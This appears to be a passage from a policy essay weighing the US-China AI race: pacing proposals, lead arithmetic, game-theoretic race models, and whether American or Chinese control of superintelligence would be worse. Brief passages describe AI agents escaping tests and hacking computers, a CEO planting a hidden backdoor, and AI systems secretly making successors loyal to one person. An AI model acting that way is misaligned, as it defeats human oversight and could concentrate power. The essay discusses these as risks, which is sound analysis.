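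Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this straight away. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that companies would need government help to agree on a slower pace, presumably because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.

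In a passage that Qian quotes, he also wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

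Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies suggested that a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". He could say the same with a lead of 18 months. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

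### How large a lead would be enough?

The lead a country needs depends on how long the safety work would take and how quickly its rival would close the gap. Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they probably couldn't. It estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had no American companies to follow, about twice the measured gap. Chinese companies copy American models and methods, and they can buy specialised training exercises months later at a much lower price. They would lose some of this help if American companies slowed down.

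A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the United States is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $r$ of its normal speed. Suppose also that a share $d$ of Chinese progress comes from following American companies, and that this share slows in proportion. After $T$ months, the remaining lead is

$$L_T = L - (1-d)(1-r)T$$

The slowdown gives researchers $(1-r)T$ months of extra time. The United States can therefore gain at most $L/(1-d)$ months of extra time before losing its lead.

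If China's progress doesn't depend on American progress at all, a seven-month lead allows seven months of delay, which is Amodei's limit. If half of Chinese progress depends on following American work, the same lead allows 14 months, which is within the year or two he wants. The Americans could spread that delay over 28 months by working at half speed. But nobody has measured $d$, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, and one half is only a guess. The formula also leaves out the chance that China would respond to an American slowdown by spending much more.

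The effect on the lead also depends on how the United States slows down. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies held back finished models for six more months of testing, they might lose no ground, because Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them. But the article acknowledges that this delay would not slow the growth of capabilities. It would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but would do little about a superintelligence that escaped during testing.

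A government would also struggle to know when it had used up its lead. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ by several months, and companies may keep their best systems private. An American president who wanted to stay at least three months ahead might therefore have to stop pacing while the real lead was still eight months.

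The nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. If OpenAI were seven months ahead of every Chinese developer but three weeks ahead of Anthropic, it could delay only three weeks for safety work without losing first place. A national lead leaves very little time for such work unless the country's companies slow down together, so Amodei's proposal for coordination between American companies may matter more for safety than another few months' lead over China.

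### What would safety rules cost?

People often object that even measures much milder than pacing would hand the lead to China. Scott Alexander tested this claim with rough arithmetic in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He considered laws such as California's, tests for catastrophic abilities, and protection for whistleblowers.

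Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added another 1 per cent for stricter rules that campaigners might want next, such as outside audits. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2 per cent would reduce the ratio to about 9.8 ($10/1.02$).

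His figures also give the cost in time. He thought that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. If every proportional increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2 per cent loss costs

$$\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 10} \times (365 \text{ to } 730 \text{ days}) \approx 3 \text{ to } 6 \text{ days}$$

Alexander compared this with the effect of selling chips to China. One analysis he cites projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if the government allowed the sale of advanced chips. By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to twice would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Somebody who opposes safety tests because of China therefore has more reason to oppose chip sales.

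The American advantage has not shrunk since he wrote. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the host Jordan Schneider put it at about tenfold in the autumn of 2026, even in the worst case.

Alexander's estimate is convincing for tests and paperwork, but it doesn't show that pacing would cause little delay. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow the development of the most capable models. A law that delayed companies by only a few days would not achieve this. By Alexander's conversion, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose about four to seven months, which could be most of the American lead.

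Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Alexander notes that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI would also help keep out Chinese spies, and that devices for tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. He also thinks a little regulation now could prevent a panicked government from imposing much more after an accident.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how a lead and rivalry each affect safety. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, with probability $s$ of success and $1 - s$ of disaster.

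Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely. When $\mu$ is large, capabilities differ greatly, and a weaker team can rarely win by taking risks.

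Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its rival, which takes no precautions, has a capability of 0.6. The rival's score is 0.6, so the leader wins only if its safety level $s$ satisfies $0.9 - s > 0.6$. The highest safety level at which it still wins is just under 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster even though the more careful team has won. If the rival's capability is 0.8, that safety level falls to just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

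This agrees with the general result for teams that know one another's capabilities. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best team and the second best, the winner's safety level is

$$s_{top} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With $e = 1$, gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 give safety levels of 0.3 and 0.1. The rival is reckless because it gains nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will take any risk for even a tiny chance of winning.

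Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level. With $e = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it a chance of success worth slightly less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.3, so it has no reason to cut corners. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium like this one, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

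The formulas in the paper also give the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. With $\mu = 2$, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

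In these examples, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. A higher $\mu$ always reduces it, because cutting corners gains a team less. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a leader has less reason to cut its precautions if it doesn't know it has a close rival. Some of these patterns have exceptions. For example, if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak, risk-taking teams.

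All the teams in this model want the same things, and the winner's precautions depend on how far behind the second team is and how much the teams dislike one another, not on nationality. By this reasoning, a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone else would be safer than an American company a week ahead. A country's research culture could still change the result if its developers valued safety more for its own sake, but the model doesn't include that.

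The capability scale has no fixed meaning in months, but a rough conversion is possible because complete safety lowers capability by one unit. If complete precautions would delay a project by 24 months, a seven-month lead equals a capability gap of 0.29. The leader would then choose a safety level of 0.29 at maximum enmity and 0.58 at half that. If complete precautions took only 12 months, the same lead would give safety levels of 0.58 and 1. Safety methods that cause less delay therefore help in the same way as a longer lead.

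A government's attempt to widen its lead can also reduce safety if it raises enmity. If chip restrictions increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. These numbers are invented, and chip restrictions might have much less effect on enmity. Chinese companies already resent the restrictions, but there is little evidence that resentment makes them take more risks.

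The gloomy results depend heavily on the assumption that the second team gains nothing except from the winner's success. If superintelligence spreads gradually, a team that finishes a month late may still have a good product and a safe country, so it has less reason to gamble. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But some safety work makes a system more useful, such as preventing an agent from deleting another team's files, and a company would do that work even in a close race.

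Other assumptions are too optimistic. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own choice is. A real developer might think its safety level was 0.9 when it was really 0.4. The paper also excludes teams so hostile to each other that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

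### Why trying to win may backfire

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and other governments understand this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. China might respond with sabotage or a limited attack on data centres before the system was finished.

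They see only three ways around this. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or rivals might hold back because they think they can win the race themselves, but then the race must be close. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead that would give American developers time for safety is also what would most tempt China to attack.

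Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter. The reply is that losing control is a risk, whereas defeat by a rival with a decisive advantage might be nearly certain. That reply is weaker if racing makes the loss of control much more likely.

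The argument should persuade only people who accept its premises. Someone who expects AI to give ordinary economic and military advantages can want an American lead without expecting China to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a war is likely at present, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. They think war could become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

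*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing with a table of payoffs. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma model of the race, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this model understates the dangers of a race, including misaligned AI, misuse and nuclear war, and they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1.

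That change alone doesn't affect the decision, because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. Racing remains the better choice unless winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, or racing against a racing rival is worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some reasons to believe that winning alone is worth less. A decisive advantage may require being 15 steps ahead rather than one. A rival could also steal the leading model or damage the data centres that run it.

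If winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, the situation becomes what *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. But this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the value of winning alone falls from 4 to 2.5, and a government thinks its rival will race with probability $p$. Racing is the better choice if

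$$2.5(1-p) + p > 3(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one third. A government that thought its rival would probably hold back, but gave it a 40 per cent chance of racing, would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, though they think a country can influence what its opponent does.

Katzke and Futerman answer that countries could check on each other. These checks could increase risk if they revealed how advanced each country's AI was, given the finding that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Inspectors would help most if they could confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing how close behind it was.

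Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why a race might damage safety research. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as a developer's systems are no more capable than its safety methods can handle. Much safety research consists of tests to detect when a system is about to exceed that limit. These tests are of little use to a developer that won't stop for fear of losing the race. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

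People who favour speed reply that alignment researchers learn most from advanced models, which can also do some of the research themselves. This might make up for some of the lost time if companies gave the models enough computing power for safety work. Advanced models would do less to speed up laws and treaties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint applies to pacing as well as racing, because another year or two may not be enough if alignment is much harder than Amodei believes.

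It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that American companies and commentators largely created the idea of a race. They add that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in one, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that talk of a race could push China into a real one. Beijing's effort to match Anthropic's Mythos suggests that American advances can also push China to race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

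But several Chinese companies already want to build AGI or superintelligence for their own reasons, and would probably continue if American companies stopped talking about a race. For now, they can't go much faster because they don't have enough chips. So in the next few years, an American sprint would probably do more to make American developers careless than to speed up Chinese ones. The danger of provoking China would grow if Beijing pooled its companies' chips or if China learned to make enough of its own.

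A government can widen its lead by slowing its rival instead of speeding up its own companies, which makes it easier to separate the time a lead provides for safety from the race that uses it up. Nick Brown, a researcher interviewed in *The Lithography Lever*, wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China an older type of chip-printing machine. China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it might come close to matching American production of AI chips within a decade. A ban could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s without requiring American companies to work faster, but it would increase safety only if they used the extra time for safety work.

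The record so far is mixed. American companies have led since 2023, and some have held models back for testing. But Amodei wrote because development had sped up drastically since the summer. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump stressed that keeping the lead over China was important. For now, the US government treats the lead as something to protect, and the companies can't easily use it for safety without government help. The lead probably allows some extra testing, but far less than seven months of it.

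### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have started to talk, but they haven't agreed to slow down. At a summit in the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Amodei praised the channel in his November essay. It could be useful if, for example, American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's computers, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether the intrusion was deliberate.

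Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

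None of this limits the computing power either country may use or lets one inspect the other's laboratories. Chinese official opinion was also hostile to Amodei's version of pacing. The state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to keep China down through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants China to join a safety agreement while the United States continues to restrict China's access to chips. American negotiators could offer to ease those restrictions, but Amodei says he wants to keep them.

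A stronger agreement would need a way to detect cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about this because it expects a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the most capable systems are commercial products and companies train them in the data centres that serve their customers. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could determine what the chips were being used for. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make it possible in the long run to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore work for some years but not indefinitely.

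If an agreement did work, it would matter less which country came first. Shared rules would improve safety most in the less careful country, and slower progress would give both countries more time to learn from each other. In the invented example at the start, the safety figures were 0.80 for the United States and 0.70 for China, and moving ten points of the chance of being first from China to the United States added one point of safety. If an agreement raised those figures to 0.88 and 0.85, the same shift would add only 0.3 points, while the agreement would add about ten. If the two countries built superintelligence together, there would be no single first country.

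An agreement that only one side kept would have the opposite effect. The first superintelligence would probably come from the country that cheated, whose developers would work in secret, with nobody outside to check their work.

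## If the system obeys its builders, does it matter which government rules them?

A country that got to superintelligence first by cheating would gain nothing if it lost control of the system, but it could gain almost everything if alignment succeeded. Many people therefore think it matters much more which country builds superintelligence once alignment is solved, because whoever commands an obedient system can do nearly anything with it, and governments would use it differently.

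Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit, since surveillance and repression would no longer need human enforcers. Its main example is Xinjiang, in western China, where the security services already combine face recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

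But the argument is about machines that don't refuse orders, so it applies to the United States as well as China. An American president with an automated army would not need anyone's cooperation either. The case for an American developer depends on whether elections, courts and a free press would still restrain whoever was in charge.

### The case for an American developer

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), Tomás B. asked readers of the forum LessWrong to defend the usual preference for AGI controlled by the US government (USG) over AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

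Erich Grunewald gave the most popular answer, which was about institutions. American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits all have some power to stop a reckless project or somebody who tries to seize control with an early AGI. The Chinese Communist Party has far more control over their Chinese counterparts. Grunewald also expected the world to hear less about accidents and bad decisions in China.

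Jackson Wagner argued that the United States can change direction more easily than China can. Americans would vote in one or two elections during the early years of AGI, and if most of them lost their jobs, they might choose something close to socialism. China has fewer ways to reconsider before somebody fixes the long-term future in place.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, pointed to American ideals. The United States has often failed to live up to them, but Americans have written a great deal about individual rights and their own failures, and language models learn from that writing. Chinese models learn from largely the same web pages, however, which reduces the American advantage.

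*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be?*, which OscarD posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, is more favourable to China than most arguments on this side. OscarD thinks ordinary people might live fairly well under CCP dominance. A party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and a superintelligent planner would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which caused a famine. But OscarD admits that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control.

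OscarD is more worried that moral progress would stop. Women, ethnic minorities and animals gained consideration largely because people were free to argue for it, and the future may contain enormous numbers of beings, such as digital minds, whose interests hardly anyone takes seriously yet. OscarD blames the system of government for this, not Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy.

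Taiwan is good evidence that culture isn't decisive. But the American record of moral reform is too mixed to fully support the argument. The United States abolished slavery three decades after Britain passed a law against it, and American factory farms treat animals no better than Chinese ones do. Free debate makes reform possible, but reform can take a very long time.

### The case against preferring America

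People who live far from both countries get less protection from American courts and elections. One participant in *About the US vs. China argument*, another LessWrong thread, wrote that such people are more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has since invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq.

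Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three fears that people often conflate: that China might conquer Western countries, that it might become so rich and admired that others copied its way of governing, and that it might make its own government impossible to overthrow. Panickssery finds the first fear unfounded, arguing that China has never attacked a country it did not border. That is slightly wrong, since a Chinese fleet fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka around 1411 and captured its king. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an empire can expand very far by conquering one neighbour after another, and Taiwan has reason to be afraid now.

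Panickssery concedes that past restraint may have come from weakness. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, and would soon have been wrong. The military record is therefore better evidence of what each government wants now than of what it would do with overwhelming power.

The third fear poses an awkward problem for people who want America to win. Grunewald noted that the realistic choice is usually whether China gets AGI three to six months after America or six to 12 months after, and seldom whether only one of them gets it. If the Chinese government gets an obedient superintelligence a year later, it can still use it to repress people in China. An American victory protects them only if the US government uses its lead to stop or overthrow the Chinese government, and few advocates of an American lead openly say they want this.

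A commenter called Ben found American ideals more attractive but also more dangerous. Americans tend to think democracy is right for everybody, whereas a Chinese system might let foreigners keep their supposedly inferior ways as long as they caused no trouble. If so, an American superintelligence would be more likely to lead to one power ruling the world.

Others disagreed about which country would share the wealth from AI more fairly. The commenter sammyboiz expected China to, because American productivity gains had gone mostly to the rich. Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes generous welfare because he thinks it makes people lazy. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) predicts that AI would help lock in an oligarchy in the United States, given how unequally the country shares its wealth now. Its author still leans slightly towards America, as a citizen of an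 American ally, but cites a Gallup poll in which both powers had negative net approval worldwide.

The answer also depends on the state of American democracy. Thane Ruthenis argued on LessWrong that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but that the current one is much more willing to test the limits of the law. Michael Dickens strongly suspected that an AGI under Donald Trump or Sam Altman would not respect democracy. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the comparison with China depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the relevant comparison is between Trump and Xi, but a 2035 arrival would require comparing the two political systems and guessing how much of the American one will have survived.

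A commenter called sanyer went further and doubted that any democracy could survive superintelligence. Whichever group controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, so the usual checks on power would stop working. Another commenter, mako yass, replied that a company could hardly keep such a system for itself. Too many employees would have to join an obvious crime and trust one another not to back out, although a chief executive might manage it alone with a hidden backdoor. The commenter sanyer answered that the accomplices could be AI systems, ordered to make later systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. That becomes easier as AI takes over more of the research.

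It is also unclear who would control an American system. The commenter O O thought the heads of the AI companies would make the decisions whatever the government wanted. Another commenter, Tachikoma, thought the company heads would give in as soon as state agents showed up.

One person could end up in command in either country, but this would be harder in the United States. A Chinese leader already holds most of the power and only needs to keep it, while an American president or chief executive would have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and rival companies, and could fail at any of these. This is a real advantage for the United States, though a smaller one if a superintelligence can overcome all these obstacles in a week.

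### McCluskey's scenarios

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, examined whether the preference for America holds up in eight possible futures in *Beating China to ASI* (2025). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He assumes that the systems are fully aligned with at least one human, and that AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution or a bit more. The scenario names below are shortened.

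| Scenario | What happens | Country it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's personality | One person's superintelligence conquers the world | Neither |
| Benign king | One superintelligence rules for the good of a broad group | Neither |
| Equal systems | Several projects reach about the same level | Neither |
| Corporate world government | Shareholders of one AI company hold the power | United States, slightly |
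| Poisoned democracy | Money and manipulation decide elections | China, weakly |
| Dying democracy | Elites stop needing voters | United States, very slightly |
| Better government | AI advisers show which policies would work | Neither |
| Little change | AI stays out of politics | United States, clearly |

In the first scenario, McCluskey expects most rulers to behave well. A ruler who could not lose power would gain nothing from hurting people, and with superhuman advice even a slightly altruistic ruler could do a lot of good. The danger is that a psychopath could hold power, and he sees no great difference between the countries in how well they prevent that.

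If a benign king ruled instead, the builders would have decided whose welfare counted. American culture might lead them to include distant strangers or even all sentient creatures. But he thinks its individualism might also make them less willing to compromise with anyone outside the project.

Being first brings no lasting benefit if several projects end up with similar capabilities. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives some reason to expect this. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

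The corporate scenario comes from Nick Bostrom's proposal, in which an AI company becomes something like a world government and people gain influence by buying shares. McCluskey prefers Hong Kong's rules for listed companies to American ones. However, he trusts American courts more, and Chinese rules mostly keep foreigners from getting voting rights. He admits he would be one of the American shareholders.

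China has the advantage when voters are easy to manipulate. If attack advertisements and foreign propaganda decide American elections, a professional elite that doesn't face elections may make better policy. McCluskey's other gloomy scenario is based on the theory that Western elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolution. AI systems are unlikely to strike, and military drones are unlikely to join rebels, so elites might take the vote back. He would then expect rule by either country to be equally authoritarian, though American culture would be slightly better.

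AI might also improve government. Americans and members of the Chinese Communist Party could both rely on it for honest forecasts of each policy's effects. McCluskey believes that most party members sincerely want a workers' paradise, so he expects fairly similar results in the two countries. He has a clear preference for America only if AI leaves governments roughly as they are, which he considers the least likely of the eight possibilities.

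He concludes that he slightly prefers an American developer but that it matters much more which scenario occurs. But he gives no probabilities, and without them the number of scenarios on each side means little. One scenario with a 10 per cent chance and a 40-point gap between the countries counts for as much as four scenarios that each have a 20 per cent chance and a five-point gap (4 points either way).

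The country could also matter a good deal by changing which scenario occurs, even if it made little difference within each one. Rule by one person seems more likely if China wins, because power there is already concentrated, and poisoned democracy can happen only if the winner is a democracy.

McCluskey also considers what would happen if one country used its lead to take over most of the world. He is less worried about Chinese rule than most Americans are, because he thinks a superintelligence would correct the Communist Party's false beliefs. The Great Leap Forward went so badly partly because officials told Mao about harvests that did not exist. Honest advice would prevent that sort of disaster, but it would not help the people of Xinjiang, because the government is harming them knowingly.

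### Do leaders differ more than countries?

McCluskey says leaders differ far more within each country than America and China differ from each other. A LessWrong commenter, robo, made the same point about companies. DeepSeek, the company that cared most about free software, was Chinese, but not because China is more libertarian than America.

Chinese history supports the view that the individual leader matters. Mao and Deng Xiaoping led the same party, and life was far better under Deng. McCluskey's two examples of fairly non-psychopathic leaders are Deng and Ronald Reagan, but Deng approved the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. A leader's character is hard to judge even decades later, and McCluskey names only a handful of leaders.

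He is probably right, but he concludes too much from it. Suppose decency among leaders follows a bell curve in each country, with the American average half a standard deviation above the Chinese one. About 94 per cent of the variation would then be within countries. But if any leader more than two standard deviations below the American average would ruin the world, that would include 2.3 per cent of American leaders and 6.7 per cent of Chinese ones, so the risk would be nearly three times as high in China.

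These figures are invented, and the gap might be reversed if American elections attract more narcissists than Chinese committees promote. But a difference that is small on average can still be large among the worst leaders, who matter most when power is absolute. Institutions also do most of their good under such leaders. Mao's famine lasted about three years because no court, newspaper or rival party could make him stop.

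American institutions have protected Americans much better than they have protected foreigners. The US government supported the Indonesian army in 1965 and 1966, while the army and its allies killed at least half a million suspected communists. An Indonesian could reasonably doubt that the worst American leader would be safer than the worst Chinese one.

The size of the group in command also matters. Robo added that individual differences average out in large groups. If 100 random Americans wrote an AI's constitution, they would probably put more weight on self-determination, and 100 random Chinese people more on unity. The averages of such groups vary only a tenth as much as individuals do, so a gap of half a standard deviation between the countries would be easy to see. David J. Higgs correctly objected that the staff of Google or of a government project are far from a random sample. Still,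 nationality should predict more about a system that answers to a large organisation than about one that answers to a single person.

### A Japanese developer

Few people have asked how a Japanese superintelligence would compare, presumably because few expect one. Japan belongs with the United States on most of the arguments above, because it has free elections, independent courts and a free press.

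Japan looks safer in some ways. It has not fought a war since 1945, and its constitution renounces war. Its prime ministers are weak. At least ten people have held the office since 2006, and a party can replace its leader without waiting for an election, so it would be harder for one person to take control of a national project. Strict limits on campaign advertising make McCluskey's poisoned democracy a little less likely.

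However, the Liberal Democratic Party has governed for all but about four years since 1955, so Japanese voters have had less practice at removing a government. Japan's past is also a reason not to judge a country by its present institutions. Japan gave all adult men the vote in 1925, but by 1937 it was invading China under army-dominated governments.

Japan's alliance with the United States makes it less clear who would control a Japanese system. Japan relies on American protection and American chips, and about 50,000 American troops are based there. If a Tokyo company came close to superintelligence, the US government would almost certainly demand access or a share of control, and Japan could hardly refuse. Once the system worked, though, Japan might no longer need American protection. Americans who prefer that an ally build superintelligence are assuming that the alliance would continue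 even then.

A Japanese project would probably not reassure China much more than an American one, because Japan is a US ally and the Chinese remember its invasion of their country. People in most other countries might find Japan the least alarming of the three. But Japan is so unlikely to build superintelligence first that this has little effect on the overall odds.

### Better alignment, more dangerous misuse

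The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* why reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would do what its commanders wanted, which might be to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his orders, so alignment helps make the plan possible.

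They consider this a tradeoff, not an inescapable dilemma. Developers could in principle align a system with everyone whose interests count, leaving no outsiders for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to help somebody else seize it. But it might also be just obedient enough to help with a single attack and still be likely to escape control later.

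The answer depends largely on whether the system keeps its builders' original goals or follows its commanders' latest wishes. If it keeps the original goals, a later dictator would find it hard to redirect, but it would become less aligned with its builders as their goals changed. A system that always follows the latest wishes avoids that problem, but it will also obey whoever commands it next just as reliably.

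Current alignment methods tend to increase the danger of misuse. Someone with enough access to a model can give it different goals with the same training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that its method, in which a model gives the training feedback by following written principles, could also make it easier to train harmful systems. A company's engineers have the most access, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a government or a dictator could coerce those engineers.

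Some safeguards against losing control of a system can also make it easier to misuse. A corrigible system lets people correct or repurpose it, which is useful if its goals turn out to be wrong. But whoever seizes the controls can repurpose it too. A very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse a tyrant's orders, but it might also refuse its designers' corrections if they had made a mistake in its goals.

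Other measures reduce one danger without increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention research that makes a model's behaviour stable under attack, independent risk assessments before release, and anything that makes a race less intense. These would help in any country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about publishing a model's parameters, which gives more people the chance to misuse it but also prevents a few people from having sole control of a powerful tool.

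Which country builds superintelligence first matters more as alignment research succeeds. If researchers found a method that worked everywhere, the risk of losing control would fall in both countries, but each government could then do what it liked with its system.

### Why people who agree about the governments disagree about location

Let $a_c$ be the chance that a superintelligence obeys its builders if country $c$ is first, and $g_c$ the chance that the people in command then govern tolerably. The chance of a future that is both under human control and tolerable is

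$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{first in } c) = a_c \times g_c$$

Suppose that two people agree on the politics, and both put $g$ at 0.6 for the United States and 0.4 for China. One expects systems to obey and sets $a$ at 0.9 in both countries, while the other expects builders to lose control and sets it at 0.1. For the first person, an American superintelligence is 18 percentage points more likely to turn out well than a Chinese one (0.54 against 0.36). For the second, the difference is only two points (0.06 against 0.04), so location matters nine times as much to the first person. Yudkowsky's view is at the extreme, since he thinks builders who can't control the system produce the same disaster whatever their politics.

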